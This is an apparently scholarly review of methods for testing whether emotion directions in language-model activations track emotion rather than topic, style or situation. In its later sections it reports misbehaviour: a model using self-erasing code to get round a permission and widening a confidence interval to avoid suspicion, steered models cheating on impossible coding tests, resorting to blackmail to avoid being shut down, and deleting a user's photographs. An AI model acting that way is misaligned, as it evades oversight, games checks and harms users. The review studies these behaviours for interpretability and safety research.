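All of these calculations start from one activation per text, so the choice of tokens comes before any subtraction. Wang and colleagues use the last token of the input. This helps in a matched group because the token is identical in every version, as long as the prompts end the same way. If angry texts often end in an exclamation mark and sad ones in a full stop, the difference in punctuation becomes a confound. In a chat prompt, the activation at the last token also reflects the coming reply more than the user's message.

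Averaging over the whole text makes the result depend less on any one token, but it includes the opening, where the emotion may not be clear yet. Suppose the emotion part of the activation is 0 for the first 49 tokens and 2 from then on. The average is 1.35 for a text with 150 tokens but only 0.78 for one with 80. The longer text seems more emotional, though the emotion is equally strong in both.

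Averaging from the 50th token gives 2 for both texts. This rule suits stories of 100 words or more, but many SEV texts would have few or no tokens left. Xing and colleagues discard stories with fewer than 60 tokens, so the shortest stories they keep contribute 11 tokens. Discarding short texts can also unbalance a dataset if some emotions tend to produce shorter stories.

For matched groups, researchers could also end every version of a scenario with the same neutral sentence and average activations only over that sentence. Any difference must then come from the earlier context rather than from the tokens being averaged. An experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues suggests this option. A user says that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" in a ten-year marriage, then describes plans for an anniversary party in the same words. Over the shared description, the "happy" score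 hardly differs between the two versions in early layers, but the difference persists in late layers. There it is largest at the word "throwing", near the start of the description, then stays small until it becomes pronounced again at the colon before the reply. The model may still carry forward a trace of a particular word such as "hard", so this method works best with keyword-free items.

| Tokens used | Suitable for | Main risk |
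|---|---|---|
| Last token | Short texts with identical endings | Final punctuation, or the tone of the coming reply |
| All tokens | Short texts of equal length | Weak emotion in the opening, and extreme values at the first token |
| From the 50th token | Stories of 100 words or more | Loss of short texts |
| A shared final sentence | Matched groups | A weaker emotional signal |

Researchers need to process the neutral texts in the same way as the emotional ones. If they average each story's activations from the 50th token onward but use only the last token of each neutral text, the components will reflect how last-token activations vary, and subtracting them may remove little of the shared content from the story averages.

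## Testing whether a direction tracks emotion, topic or style

Matching and centring only remove confounds that researchers have thought of. To find out what a direction tracks, they have to test it on material that separates emotion from the suspected confound. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Test | What it can rule out | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity across topics | The activations reflect topic | Grief over a death is closer to other texts about death than to grief over a lost career |
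| Transfer between texts with and without emotion words | The direction reflects emotion words | A probe trained on one kind of text is near chance on the other |
| Changing only a number, or replacing words with nonsense | The direction reflects sentence form | The score ignores what the number means, or stays accurate on nonsense |
| Transfer to other datasets and images | The direction reflects one source's habits | It works only on its own source |
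| Activity on ordinary text, and overlap with other directions | The direction responds to much besides emotion | It behaves like a random direction |
| Steering and removal, compared with controls | Any disturbance of the same size would do | Random directions change the output just as much |

### Similarity across topics

Keeman's first set of vignettes covers three topics for each emotion. The grief vignettes, for example, are about a death, a ruined career and a break-up. If a model's activations mainly reflect emotion, they should be similar across the three grief topics.

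Keeman measured the average cosine similarity between vignettes that share an emotion but not a topic, and compared it with their average similarity to vignettes about other emotions. The effect is the gap between the two averages. A permutation test shuffles the emotion labels many times and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

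Six models and eight emotions make 48 tests, of which two or three should reach p < 0.05 by chance. Keeman therefore corrected for the number of tests, and none of the results remained significant. The two strongest results were for grief. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, grief vignettes on different topics had an average similarity of 0.956 with each other and 0.802 with vignettes for other emotions (p = 0.006). In the base Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.991 and 0.961 (p = 0.004). Keeman finds it notable that the same emotion stood out in two model families. But both models read the same 12 grief vignettes, so a quirk of those texts, such as a slow and quiet style, could have produced both results.

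The tests also had little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect. In Keeman's simulations, power reached 80% for gaps of at least 0.009, but most observed gaps were between 0.001 and 0.005, where power was only about 20% to 40%. The 0.009 threshold also seems too low for some models, since the grief gap in Llama was 0.154 and still wasn't significant after correction.

Keeman's probes distinguished the eight emotions with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, but these scores don't establish whether the activations group by emotion across topics. Keeman balanced the training and test data by emotion without holding out topics, so the probes could have recognised some of the grief vignettes by their topic.

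Keeman estimates that an adequate test needs about 12 vignettes per topic instead of four. AIPsy-Affect still has four per topic, but it covers six topics, which gives each emotion 240 pairs of vignettes on different topics. The first set had 48 such pairs per emotion, and the design Keeman recommends would have 432.

A simpler test would train a probe on two topics and try it on the third. A probe trained only on grief over deaths and lost careers should still detect grief after a break-up. Centring the activations by subtracting the mean they all share might also make the similarity test more sensitive, because that mean probably accounts for most of the cosine similarities above 0.95.

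### Transfer with and without emotion words

Keeman tested whether probes rely on emotion words by training them on descriptions that contain such words and applying them to the vignettes, which don't, and then doing the reverse. In the table, "loss" is how far the AUROC falls below that of a probe trained on the same kind of text as the test text.

| Model | From texts with emotion words to vignettes | Loss | From vignettes to texts with emotion words | Loss |
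|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.809 | 0.124 | 0.924 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.852 | 0.102 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.056 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.927 | 0.061 | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.921 | 0.066 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.943 | 0.046 | 0.958 | 0.042 |

A probe that detected only emotion words would score about 0.5 on the vignettes. All six probes scored much higher, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection.

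Probes trained on vignettes transferred better in every model, and Keeman concludes that texts without emotion words give a purer signal. But texts with emotion words are easier to classify, whatever the probe was trained on. The losses account for this difference in difficulty, and in three of the four larger models they differ by less than 0.01 between the two directions of transfer. Only the 1B models show a clear advantage for training on vignettes.

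Topic could also have helped the probes, because both sets include sad texts about loss. Testing the probes only on texts about grief over a career would remove most of that overlap.

Keeman also checked whether the activations cluster by emotion or by the set a text comes from. The silhouette score compares each text's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It is 1 for well-separated groups and 0 for overlapping ones. In four of the six models, grouping by set gave a higher score than grouping by emotion. In the base Llama-3-8B, for example, the score was 0.117 for set and 0.044 for emotion. In the instruction-tuned version, emotion had the higher score, 0.091 compared with 0.066 for set.

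This doesn't contradict the transfer results, because a probe can use a direction that accounts for little of the overall variation. The comparison is also somewhat biased against emotion. There are eight emotions but only two sets, and a text is more likely to lie near another group when there are seven others instead of one. The sets also differ in their writers and narrators, not only in emotion words. Subtracting each set's average before measuring the clusters would remove these general differences.

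In another experiment, Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into a model's processing of the vignettes. An attempt counted as a success if the model's answer shifted towards the emotion of the source text. All 17 attempts succeeded when the source text and vignette had different emotions, and seven of eight succeeded when they had the same emotion. Keeman concludes that the copied activation carries only a general signal that something emotional is going on, but under the stated definition of success, the result contradicts this. If copying from a rage text makes the model answer "rage" for a grief vignette, the activation must carry something specific to rage.

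### Numbers, nonsense words and pronouns

When only a number changes, as in the Tylenol prompts, topic and style can't explain the rise in Claude's "afraid" score. But the direction could still be responding to the size of the number. To rule this out, researchers need prompts in which a larger number is good news, such as "We have enough food for 2 days" with the 2 changed to 60. If the "afraid" score rises with the dose but falls with the supply of food, the model must be using what the number means.

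Replacing real words with invented ones tests the opposite possibility, that sentence form alone produces the result. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used this control on a valence direction built from nine stories, one per emotion. They generated 50 paraphrases of each story, averaged the activations in Qwen3-4B for each emotion, and took the main direction along which the nine averages differ. This direction, computed without sentiment labels, separated positive from negative sentences in film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, compared with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews.

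With nonsense words, the AUC fell to about chance (0.5). The nonsense texts kept the original punctuation, rhythm and sentence length, so these can't explain the original score. But nonsense removes both emotion words and situations, so this test can't show which of the two the direction depends on. The transfer test with keyword-free texts is still needed.

The film reviews provide some evidence about whether a direction tracks topic. The nine stories include only one per emotion, so topic and emotion are completely confounded, even with 50 paraphrases of each story. The reviews have little to do with the stories' topics, so a direction that works on them must track something more general. That could be approval rather than emotion, because a reviewer can praise a film without expressing joy.

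Changing the pronoun in each sentence can test whether a direction depends on who has the experience. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) applied this test to a "pain direction" from earlier research, computed by comparing sentences about pain with matched sentences about fear, sadness, other negative emotions and painless bodily sensations. Each sentence has a first-person and a third-person version. The directions from the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.73 in three models, so much of the direction is the same whoever is in pain.

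The first-person direction also separated first-person from third-person pain with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. On control sentences with the same pronouns but no pain, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.63, so detecting the word "I" explains a small part of the separation. The rest depends on the combination of pain and person. Emotion datasets could use the same design by writing every emotional item and every neutral control in both the first and third person.

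### Other datasets, prompts and images

A direction may work well on new texts from the same source just because they are written in a similar way. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) computed emotion vectors from the short GPT-4 scenarios used in *Representation Engineering* and tested them on other datasets. Each test paired a text showing the target emotion with one showing a different emotion. The vector was correct if it gave the first text the higher score, so chance accuracy was 50%. The table shows accuracy averaged over emotions, using the best layer for each.

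| Test texts | Llama 3.1 8B, own vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 vectors | Gemma 2 9B, own vectors | Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions (crowd-enVENT) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The same, with emotion words hidden | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Everyday dialogues | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Tweets | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The vectors from GPT-4's scenarios did about as well as vectors from each dataset's own texts, so they must contain something common to all these sources. The particular topics and writing style of GPT-4's scenarios can't explain the result.

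Valence alone would explain part of this accuracy. An "anger" vector that measured only unpleasantness would be right on the tweets whenever the other text was happy or surprised, and half the time when it was sad or fearful. Its accuracy would be 75% if the four emotions were equally common. In Llama, the GPT-4 vectors scored barely above that level on tweets, with 77.5% for fear and 79% for sadness. On the event descriptions, where the corresponding figure is 70%, they scored 91% for anger and 97% for disgust, so they must distinguish between negative emotions there. Pairing each text only with others of the same valence would make this a much better test.

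Maheswaran and Desarkar also trained a separate probe for each of several prompts, and the choice of prompt made a larger difference. The probe on Llama's last layer classified 79% of the tweets correctly with a short instruction to identify the emotion, 56% with a longer instruction that had the same purpose, and 54% with no instruction. A prompt as long as the longer instruction, but with worked examples, gave 75%, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

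The wording of the prompt also affected the emotion vectors in early layers, even though subtracting one text from another should cancel a shared instruction. Treating activations as a simple sum of emotion, topic and other parts therefore seems to be a poor approximation in those layers. In Gemma's early layers, vectors for the same emotion from different datasets sometimes pointed in opposite directions. They became similar from the middle layers onward, so a transfer test at a single early layer could fail for an emotion that the model represents consistently in later layers.

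Images allow a more demanding test because they contain no emotion words and no writing style. Xing and colleagues used three models that process both text and images. They computed vectors for Ekman's six emotions from stories by three text generators and from four image sources. Within one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of 0.15 to 0.31. These values are low, but two random directions in a space with about 4,000 dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero.

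They also tested whether the emotions have similar relationships in text and images. They fitted a rotation that lines up the text vectors for five emotions with the corresponding image vectors, then checked whether it also lined up the sixth. For three of the image sources, the cosine similarity for the sixth emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons were clearly better than with shuffled labels. For RAF-DB, a collection of real faces, the similarity was only 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of nine comparisons were clearly better than with shuffled labels. The RAF-DB vectors place disgust unusually close to happiness, so the weaker result probably reflects how that collection depicts or labels emotions.

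Adding a text vector while a model processed an image of a face changed the emotion it reported about as much as adding an image vector did. In Qwen3-VL, steering changed the reported emotion for 47% of faces but the reported gender for only 2%, so the vectors don't just disrupt the model's answers in general. But a vector that only makes the word "angry" more likely would produce the same pattern, since "angry" isn't an answer to a question about gender. The model's longer descriptions are better evidence, because they mentioned facial cues that fit the added emotion.

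### Activity on ordinary text

Hollowell ran Gemma's 171 emotion vectors over 47,274 documents and recorded the tokens where each vector's activation peaked in its top passages. The emotion vectors had 51.5% of their peaks on structural tokens (numerals, punctuation, whitespace and function words), compared with 66.0% for random directions, so they pass the test by a small margin.

Some structural peaks are not failures. Numerals are the largest group, with the top peak for 36 of the 171 vectors. In the stored passages, these are digits in anonymised names, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", which is about joy even though the single strongest token is "1". Other peaks are harder to defend, such as a patent for a combustion engine that appeared among the strongest passages for both "desperate" and "surprised".

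Related vectors also share many peaks. Eight of the ten vectors related to joy peak on the same token in the same document. The 320 strongest passages for 16 vectors related to fear contain only 72 different peaks. This test therefore provides no evidence that the vectors for "scared" and "frightened" represent different emotions, although it covers only extreme scores.

Hollowell also checked 148 cases in which one of a vector's top documents contained the emotion word itself. The vector peaked on that word in only nine cases (6.1%). Hollowell treats this as a weakness of using peaks to interpret a vector. It also suggests that the vectors don't mainly detect their own emotion words, since they would then have peaked on them much more often. The rate is still well above chance, because the top documents average about 1,150 tokens.

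Finally, Hollowell compared each vector's score on its own stories with its scores on ordinary text. The stories scored higher for all 171 vectors, by between 1.01 and 3.86 standard deviations of the scores on ordinary text. The gap was smallest for vague distress, such as "troubled" and "upset", and largest for distinctive emotions, such as "playful". But the stories are fiction and most of the ordinary text isn't, so genre could account for some of the gap. Comparing each vector's score on its own stories with its score on the stories for the other 170 emotions would avoid this problem.

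### Overlap with a pain direction

If directions represent what their labels say, their similarities should make sense. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ferrara compared the pain direction with six others.

| Direction | Cosine similarity to pain |
|---|---|
| Joy | 0.24 |
| Anger | 0.16 |
| Calm | 0.00 |
| Ocean, bread and music | 0.03 at most |

The topic results are as expected, but joy is closer to pain than anger is. A shared sentence format could explain this. Ferrara computed the joy and anger directions from 30 first-person sentences each, all ending in "I feel:", and subtracted the average for neutral sentences. Any effect of the format that the neutral sentences don't share would remain in both directions and make them look alike.

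If the format produced the overlap with pain, the calm direction should overlap with pain too, since Ferrara used the same format for calm. But the similarity between calm and pain is zero. Arousal fits the results better, since joy and anger are both more intense than calm, but it doesn't explain why joy is closer to pain than anger is.

Part of the explanation may be that the pain direction comes from a comparison with fear, sadness and other negative states, which are about as unpleasant as pain. Subtracting them removes most of the unpleasantness that the pain direction would otherwise share with anger and that would set it apart from joy. Random variation could also matter, because 30 sentences per emotion give noisy directions, and noise lowers their similarity to other directions. Anger's figure might be lower just because its sentences vary more.

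Computing the pain, joy, anger and calm directions against the same neutral sentences would remove the difference in baseline, and adding "I feel:" to those sentences would control for the format. If the joy direction were still closer to the pain direction than the anger direction was, researchers would have good reason to doubt that the pain direction represents pain.

### Steering and removal compared with random directions

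A change in output after steering shows only that the model is sensitive to the added direction. Any large enough disturbance will change a model's answers, so the effect of steering has to be larger than the effect of adding random directions of the same size.

In a November 2026 workshop paper, Khan and colleagues show how much "equal size" matters. Their eight emotion directions span a seven-dimensional space because they sum to zero. They removed this space from the activations of two Qwen2.5 models and had the models classify 600 tweets as positive or negative. They then compared the results with those from removing random seven-dimensional spaces.

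| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any removal (%) | 87.17 | 87.50 |
| Loss from removing the emotion space (points) | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Loss from removing a random space (points) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Share of activation energy changed, emotion space (%) | 4.66 | 8.10 |
| Share of activation energy changed, random space (%) | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Extra loss from the emotion space at equal energy (points) | 2.39 | 1.10 |

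Energy here is the squared length of the change, as a share of the squared length of the activation. Removing the emotion space looks 12 to 21 times as harmful as removing a random space, but it also changes the activations far more. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction of the emotion component from each text, just enough to match the energy of the random removal. Since energy grows with the square of that fraction,

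*fraction removed ≈ √(energy of random removal / energy of full emotion removal)*

This gives about 41% in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. The extra loss remaining at equal energy was about 14 of the 600 tweets in the smaller model and about 7 in the larger one.

After correction for eight comparisons, the result for the smaller model is fairly solid (p = 0.002), but the result for the larger model is borderline (p = 0.042), and a stricter confidence interval for it includes zero. On 600 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and none of the effects was significant after correction. Emotion directions may still matter for film reviews, because the smaller model's uncorrected 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 1.49 points, which includes a loss as large as the larger model's loss on tweets.

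Even a solid effect would not show that the models classify sentiment through emotion. Measured by squared length, the emotion space contains between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction computed directly from positive and negative texts, while a random space contains about 1% or less. Removing any space that contains this much of the sentiment direction should make sentiment classification worse, whether or not the space is related to emotion. The steering results also fit this explanation, because in every test the sentiment direction had a larger effect than the valence direction built from emotions. Khan and colleagues therefore conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

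A further test would be to exclude the sentiment direction from the emotion space and remove only the rest. If this still did more harm than a random removal, shared sentiment could not be the whole explanation.

A small effect of removal is also hard to interpret, because models can store the same information in several places. When Radwan and colleagues removed their valence direction and retrained a sentiment probe on what remained, the probe's AUC dropped only from 0.909 to 0.907, but this was well outside the range for removing random directions. The valence direction carries some sentiment information, but almost all of that information is also available in the rest of the activations.

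Random directions are easy to outperform as a control because activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and most random directions barely overlap with these. Directions for other emotions are a harder control, as one of Ferrara's experiments illustrates. Ferrara added a direction of fixed length to a model's activations while the model had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp.

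| Direction added | Qwen2.5-7B deletes the photographs (%) | Qwen2.5-32B deletes the photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Pain | 44.3 | 80.2 |
| Sadness | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| Fear | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Random | 28.2 | 22.5 |

In the 7B model, the random direction did more damage than sadness, so the damage under sadness is not evidence that sadness makes the model destructive. Pain had a much larger effect than any other direction in both models, which suggests that the effect is specific to pain. But when Ferrara replaced the lamp with a switch that does nothing, pain and sadness led the 32B model to delete the photographs equally often, in about 56% of trials. Whether an effect looks specific to one emotion can therefore depend on the alternative the model is offered.

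Directions of equal length can also disrupt the model by different amounts. In other experiments, Ferrara rescaled the random directions until they changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. The rescaled directions were 0.94 to 1.31 times as long as the pain direction, so the correction was modest, but it could be larger for other directions.

With a matched dataset, researchers can also build a control by shuffling the emotion labels within each matched group and computing a direction from the shuffled data in the usual way. Unlike random directions, the shuffled-label directions lie along dimensions in which the texts' activations vary, but they have no consistent relation to emotion. Researchers can compute directions for topics, such as work versus health, from the same texts. If the emotion direction changes the model's behaviour more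 than both kinds of control when all are applied at the same size, the effect is unlikely to come from general disruption or from the topics tested.

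## Whether emotion can be separated from the situation that causes it

Fear usually comes with a threat and grief with a loss, so a writer who changes the emotion in a text usually changes the situation too. Keeman's rage vignette includes a stolen college fund that its control lacks, so the difference in activations between them could represent anger or betrayal by a relative. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the event fixed and asking for different emotions, but the resulting direction may then represent the request rather than the emotion.

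However, events don't determine emotions by themselves, so the two may be partly separable. Suppose an airline cancels the last flight from Dublin to Lisbon. One traveller despairs because her father is having emergency surgery in Lisbon. Another is relieved because his father is having surgery in Dublin, and his employer was sending him to Lisbon for a meeting.

### Appraisal theory

Psychologists explain such cases with appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event. *Emotions and Appraisals in Human and AI-Generated Song Lyrics about Queer Lives* (2026) summarises one influential version, in which six kinds of judgement are enough to distinguish 15 emotions. The table applies four common kinds of judgement to the traveller whose father is in Lisbon.

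| Judgement | What she thinks about the cancellation | Likely emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | It keeps her from her father | Distress of some kind |
| Cause | The airline forgot to schedule a crew | Anger |
| Cause | She ignored a warning about a strike | Guilt |
| Control | There is no other way to get there | Despair |
| Certainty | There may or may not be a seat tomorrow | Anxiety |

Causing a situation is easy to confuse with controlling it. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which uses 17 appraisal dimensions, notes that whoever starts a situation can later lose control of it. For example, an airline that cancels a flight may be unable to rebook anyone.

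In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak and colleagues looked for appraisals in activations. The crowd-enVENT writers had rated their own events on 23 appraisal variables, and the researchers trained a regression to predict each rating from the activations, which gave them one direction per appraisal. They removed the part of each direction that it shared with the others, then added the rest to the activations at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. Raising "other-agency", the judgement that somebody else caused the event, made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it produced more "guilt". The same change had no effect in late layers and gave implausible results in early ones.

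So appraisal directions can change which emotion a model infers, as the theory suggests. But the events people caused themselves differ in more than agency from the events others inflicted on them, so the "other-agency" direction may also encode a good deal about quarrelling and crime. The researchers also leave open whether appraisals cause the inferred emotion in the model or only correlate with it.

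### Peiris's objection

Peiris sets out two hypotheses that both fit most of the published results on emotion vectors. The first is that models have internal representations that work like emotions and drive behaviour. The second is that models represent the structure of situations, such as how tight the constraints are and how likely someone is to be watching, and then continue in whatever way fits. On this view, an agent running out of options takes extreme measures because characters in such stories do, and the "desperate" vector becomes active because people describe those situations in the language of desperation.

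The first part of the objection is that an emotion vector picks up anything that correlates with the label, such as a shortage of options in stories about desperation. Peiris thinks this problem is inherent in any method that starts from human emotion labels, rather than a fault in particular stories. Better writing can't fix it if every convincing story about desperation has a character who is short of options.

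The emotion vectors also can't capture every difference between situations. After centring, 171 vectors span at most 170 dimensions. Activations in Gemma 2 27B have 4,608 dimensions, so at least 4,438 lie outside that space. Two situations whose activations differ only in those dimensions get the same score on every emotion, even if the difference affects what the model does next.

Peiris's evidence comes mainly from the system card, or testing report, that Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Steering the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions or personality traits such as "perfectionist" reduced them. Peiris attributes the reduction to paranoia and perfectionism both moving the model into a careful, risk-aware context. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate"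 score rose during the honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick and rose briefly when it doubted the trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then replaced "desperate" as the model presented an incorrect proof.

Peiris thinks the satisfaction would be odd if the vectors were functional emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But I think appraisal theory predicts this pattern.

People's emotions depend on what they believe they have achieved, so a student who hasn't noticed the mistake in a proof is pleased with the proof. The perfectionism result is harder to dismiss, but it isn't stronger evidence for situations than for emotions either, because paranoid people and perfectionists both tend to be careful.

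Peiris also points out that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more on coding tasks without sounding desperate, and argues that it should have sounded desperate if desperation were the cause. However, in the blackmail test by Sofroniew and colleagues, steering with the same vector did make the model's reasoning increasingly frantic.

### The proposed test

The test also relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Its training needs no emotion labels. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

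In two episodes in the system card, Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. It used self-erasing code to get around a permission, and it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported features for these episodes, including "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion", but no emotion scores. For the failed tasks, such as the impossible proof, it reported emotion scores but no features. Peiris proposes filling both gaps:

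1. Compute emotion scores for the concealment episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, something important for safety lies outside the emotion space. If they rise and fall with the features, the emotional reading survives.
2. Look up the features for the failed tasks. If features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector or together with it, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation.

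If the "desperate" vector stayed flat in the concealment episodes, that would matter a lot to anyone who monitors models with emotion vectors, but it wouldn't show what the vector represents when it is active. Sofroniew and colleagues already say that emotion representations are not the only cause of the behaviours they studied, so they could accept a flat result without giving up their view. The timing test has a similar weakness, because appraisal theory also predicts that an assessment of the situation comes first and the emotion follows from it.

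The features' names also need checking. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) looked for emotional features by comparing eight emotional texts with eight neutral ones about subjects such as cooking and the weather. Each emotional text activated dozens of features. Because the texts differed in subject as well as emotion, a feature for grief and a feature for funerals would both count as emotional.

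Peiris also suggests comparing cosine similarities. The feature for "unsafe and risky code" has a similarity of about 0.13 with each of its ten nearest emotion vectors, and the same figures for the concealment features would show whether they lie in the same region. Individual similarities can understate a feature's overlap with the emotion vectors as a group. Ten perpendicular vectors, each with a similarity of 0.13, would together account for 10 × 0.13², or 17%, of the feature's squared length, while ten pointing the same way would account for only 2%. It would be more informative to measure the share that lies in the space spanned by all the emotion vectors and compare it with the share for unrelated features.

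### What the experiments on Claude can answer

The best reply to Peiris comes from cases where the emotion changes and the described situation doesn't. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. In early layers, the emotion's vector was active at the emotion word in both versions. By the late layers, it had dropped to nearly zero in the negated version and stayed high in the other. This difference doesn't require the user to describe a threat or a loss, so the vectors respond to a reported feeling as well as to its usual causes. It isn't obvious why a direction for "few options left" would respond this way, unless the model infers the missing situation from the emotion word.

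Steering can also help test whether emotion is separable from the situation, because it changes the model's activations without changing the prompt. Across seven coding tasks with impossible tests, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. But steering can also change how the model interprets the same prompt. In the blackmail test, the steered model wrote that it was about to be "permanently destroyed in minutes" and that a threat was its only chance. That might be a desperate reading of the situation, or the vector might carry the information that the model's options have run out.

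One of the Tylenol prompts somewhat supports Peiris's view. When the user feels great after taking 8,000 mg, the "terrified" score still rises on the user's words. Sofroniew and colleagues say this reflects the model's "situational assessment rather than the speaker's expressed emotional state". It could also reflect alarm on the user's behalf, which would be an emotion, though not the user's. None of these experiments keeps an event fixed and changes only how a person judges it.

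### Should each emotion have one direction?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross question the search for stable emotion directions. They cite a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent and specific brain regions for categories such as fear. Later work found that the brain patterns vary between people and between instances of the same emotion. If human fear has no consistent brain pattern, a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like a learned meaning than an emotional process. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also argues that an emotion is not a single vector.

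Averaging activations always produces a direction, even when the texts have little in common. Suppose half the fear texts lie at (2, 3) and the other half at (2, −3). Their average is (2, 0), which looks like a clean fear direction, but each text has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with it. Fear of an attacker and fear of a diagnosis might differ in this way. Researchers can check by computing a direction for each kind of fear and reporting how similar the directions are and how much individual texts vary.

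The objection is weaker against claims about concepts, which are mostly the kind Sofroniew and colleagues make. A model could have one stable concept of fear even if people's brains have no stable pattern for being afraid. Goldenberg and Gross also say that Claude's emotion representations don't narrow attention or otherwise reorganise processing, which seems premature. A model's sequence of computations is fixed, but how much each token draws on earlier ones changes with the text. Researchers could therefore measure whether frightening versions of a scenario concentrate attention on the threat.

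### The same flight with different goals

A writer can keep the event the same and reverse what the traveller wants. Suppose Nadia is at Dublin airport, booked on the last flight to Lisbon. In one version, her father is having emergency surgery in Lisbon and her employer wants her at a meeting in Dublin. In the other, the surgery is in Dublin and the meeting is in Lisbon. Both versions use the same words, and her father is ill in both.

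| Father's surgery | The airline cancels the flight | The flight boards on time |
|---|---|---|
| In Lisbon | Despair | Relief |
| In Dublin | Relief | Despair, because she has to leave |

Averaging the two despair texts and subtracting the average of the two relief texts gives

*direction = ½ (Lisbon, cancelled + Dublin, on time) − ½ (Lisbon, on time + Dublin, cancelled)*

Each city and each outcome appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their separate contributions cancel. This leaves the interaction between them, which researchers usually treat as a nuisance when centring. A direction computed this way, and confirmed on other events, couldn't represent cancelled flights or illness. It could still represent whether someone gets what they want, which is an appraisal.

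Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, built matched stories to test models' answers. One story has eight versions, which vary whether Amy wants to attend a state or a private college, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which of the two she gets into. Computing emotion directions from such stories is a proposal, but the study shows that they can convey emotions people agree on. About 20 people answered each question, and their answers about emotions in stories like Amy's matched the majority 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

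Their results are also a reason not to take the labels from theory. In a second set of stories, which varied safety and expectedness, people agreed with one another on 69% of the emotion questions but with the theory's label on only 41%. All 1,280 items come from 20 background stories, which is too few for a dataset of activations.

Varying whether an event serves a person's goals mostly separates good feelings from bad ones. To separate anger from guilt, the writer also has to vary who is to blame, for example the airline for its scheduling or Nadia for disregarding the strike warning. Models may not pick up on this difference. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), all the models linked emotions to whether an event served a person's goals, but Llama 3's ratings of who was accountable did not differ significantly between emotions. It makes sense to ask the model who is to blame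 before interpreting its activations, since a missing anger direction might only mean that the model did not recognize who was at fault.

### The same flight with different beliefs

Changing what Nadia knows tests Peiris's hypothesis more directly, because it separates her options from her emotion. Her father is in Lisbon in all four versions.

| What the airline has done | Nadia believes it has cancelled the flight | Nadia believes the flight is on time |
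|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the flight | Despairs, and can't get there | Is calm, but can't get there |
| Kept the flight on time | Despairs, but could get there | Is calm, and can get there |

A direction for Nadia's despair should score high whenever she *believes* the flight is cancelled, while a direction for running out of options should do so whenever it really is cancelled. If the "desperate" vector's score depended on what she believed, that would be strong evidence against the simplest version of the situational view.

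Peiris could reasonably reply that the model represents the situation as Nadia sees it, but this brings the situational view so close to appraisal theory that the two become hard to distinguish. The opposite result would also need careful interpretation. A reader who knows that the flight is cancelled may feel dread while Nadia calmly buys a coffee, and the vector could be tracking the reader's likely emotion rather than the facts.

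### Different events with the same appraisal

The writer can also replace the flight with another obstacle and keep the appraisal the same. A snowstorm closes the road, a ferry breaks down, or an embassy refuses a visa, and each time Nadia can't reach her father and can do nothing about it. If a direction computed from the flight texts detects despair in all of these, airports and airlines can't explain its success. Tests of transfer across topics also change the situation, but they match only the emotion's label, so the texts may involve different judgements, as with grief over a death and grief over a career.

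Success here would fit Peiris's hypothesis just as well, because "no way to reach the goal" is a description of a situation. The more telling comparison is between texts that share an emotion but differ in appraisal. People could rate each text for despair and for several appraisals, and researchers could then fit

*vector score = a × despair + b₁ × control + b₂ × certainty + … + error*

and test the fit on new events. If the despair rating still improved the predictions after the appraisals were in, the vector would contain something that those appraisals don't capture. If it added nothing, the situational view would gain support, though a noisy despair rating could produce the same result. The crowd-enVENT collection already has appraisal ratings and emotion labels, so a first attempt wouldn't require new texts.

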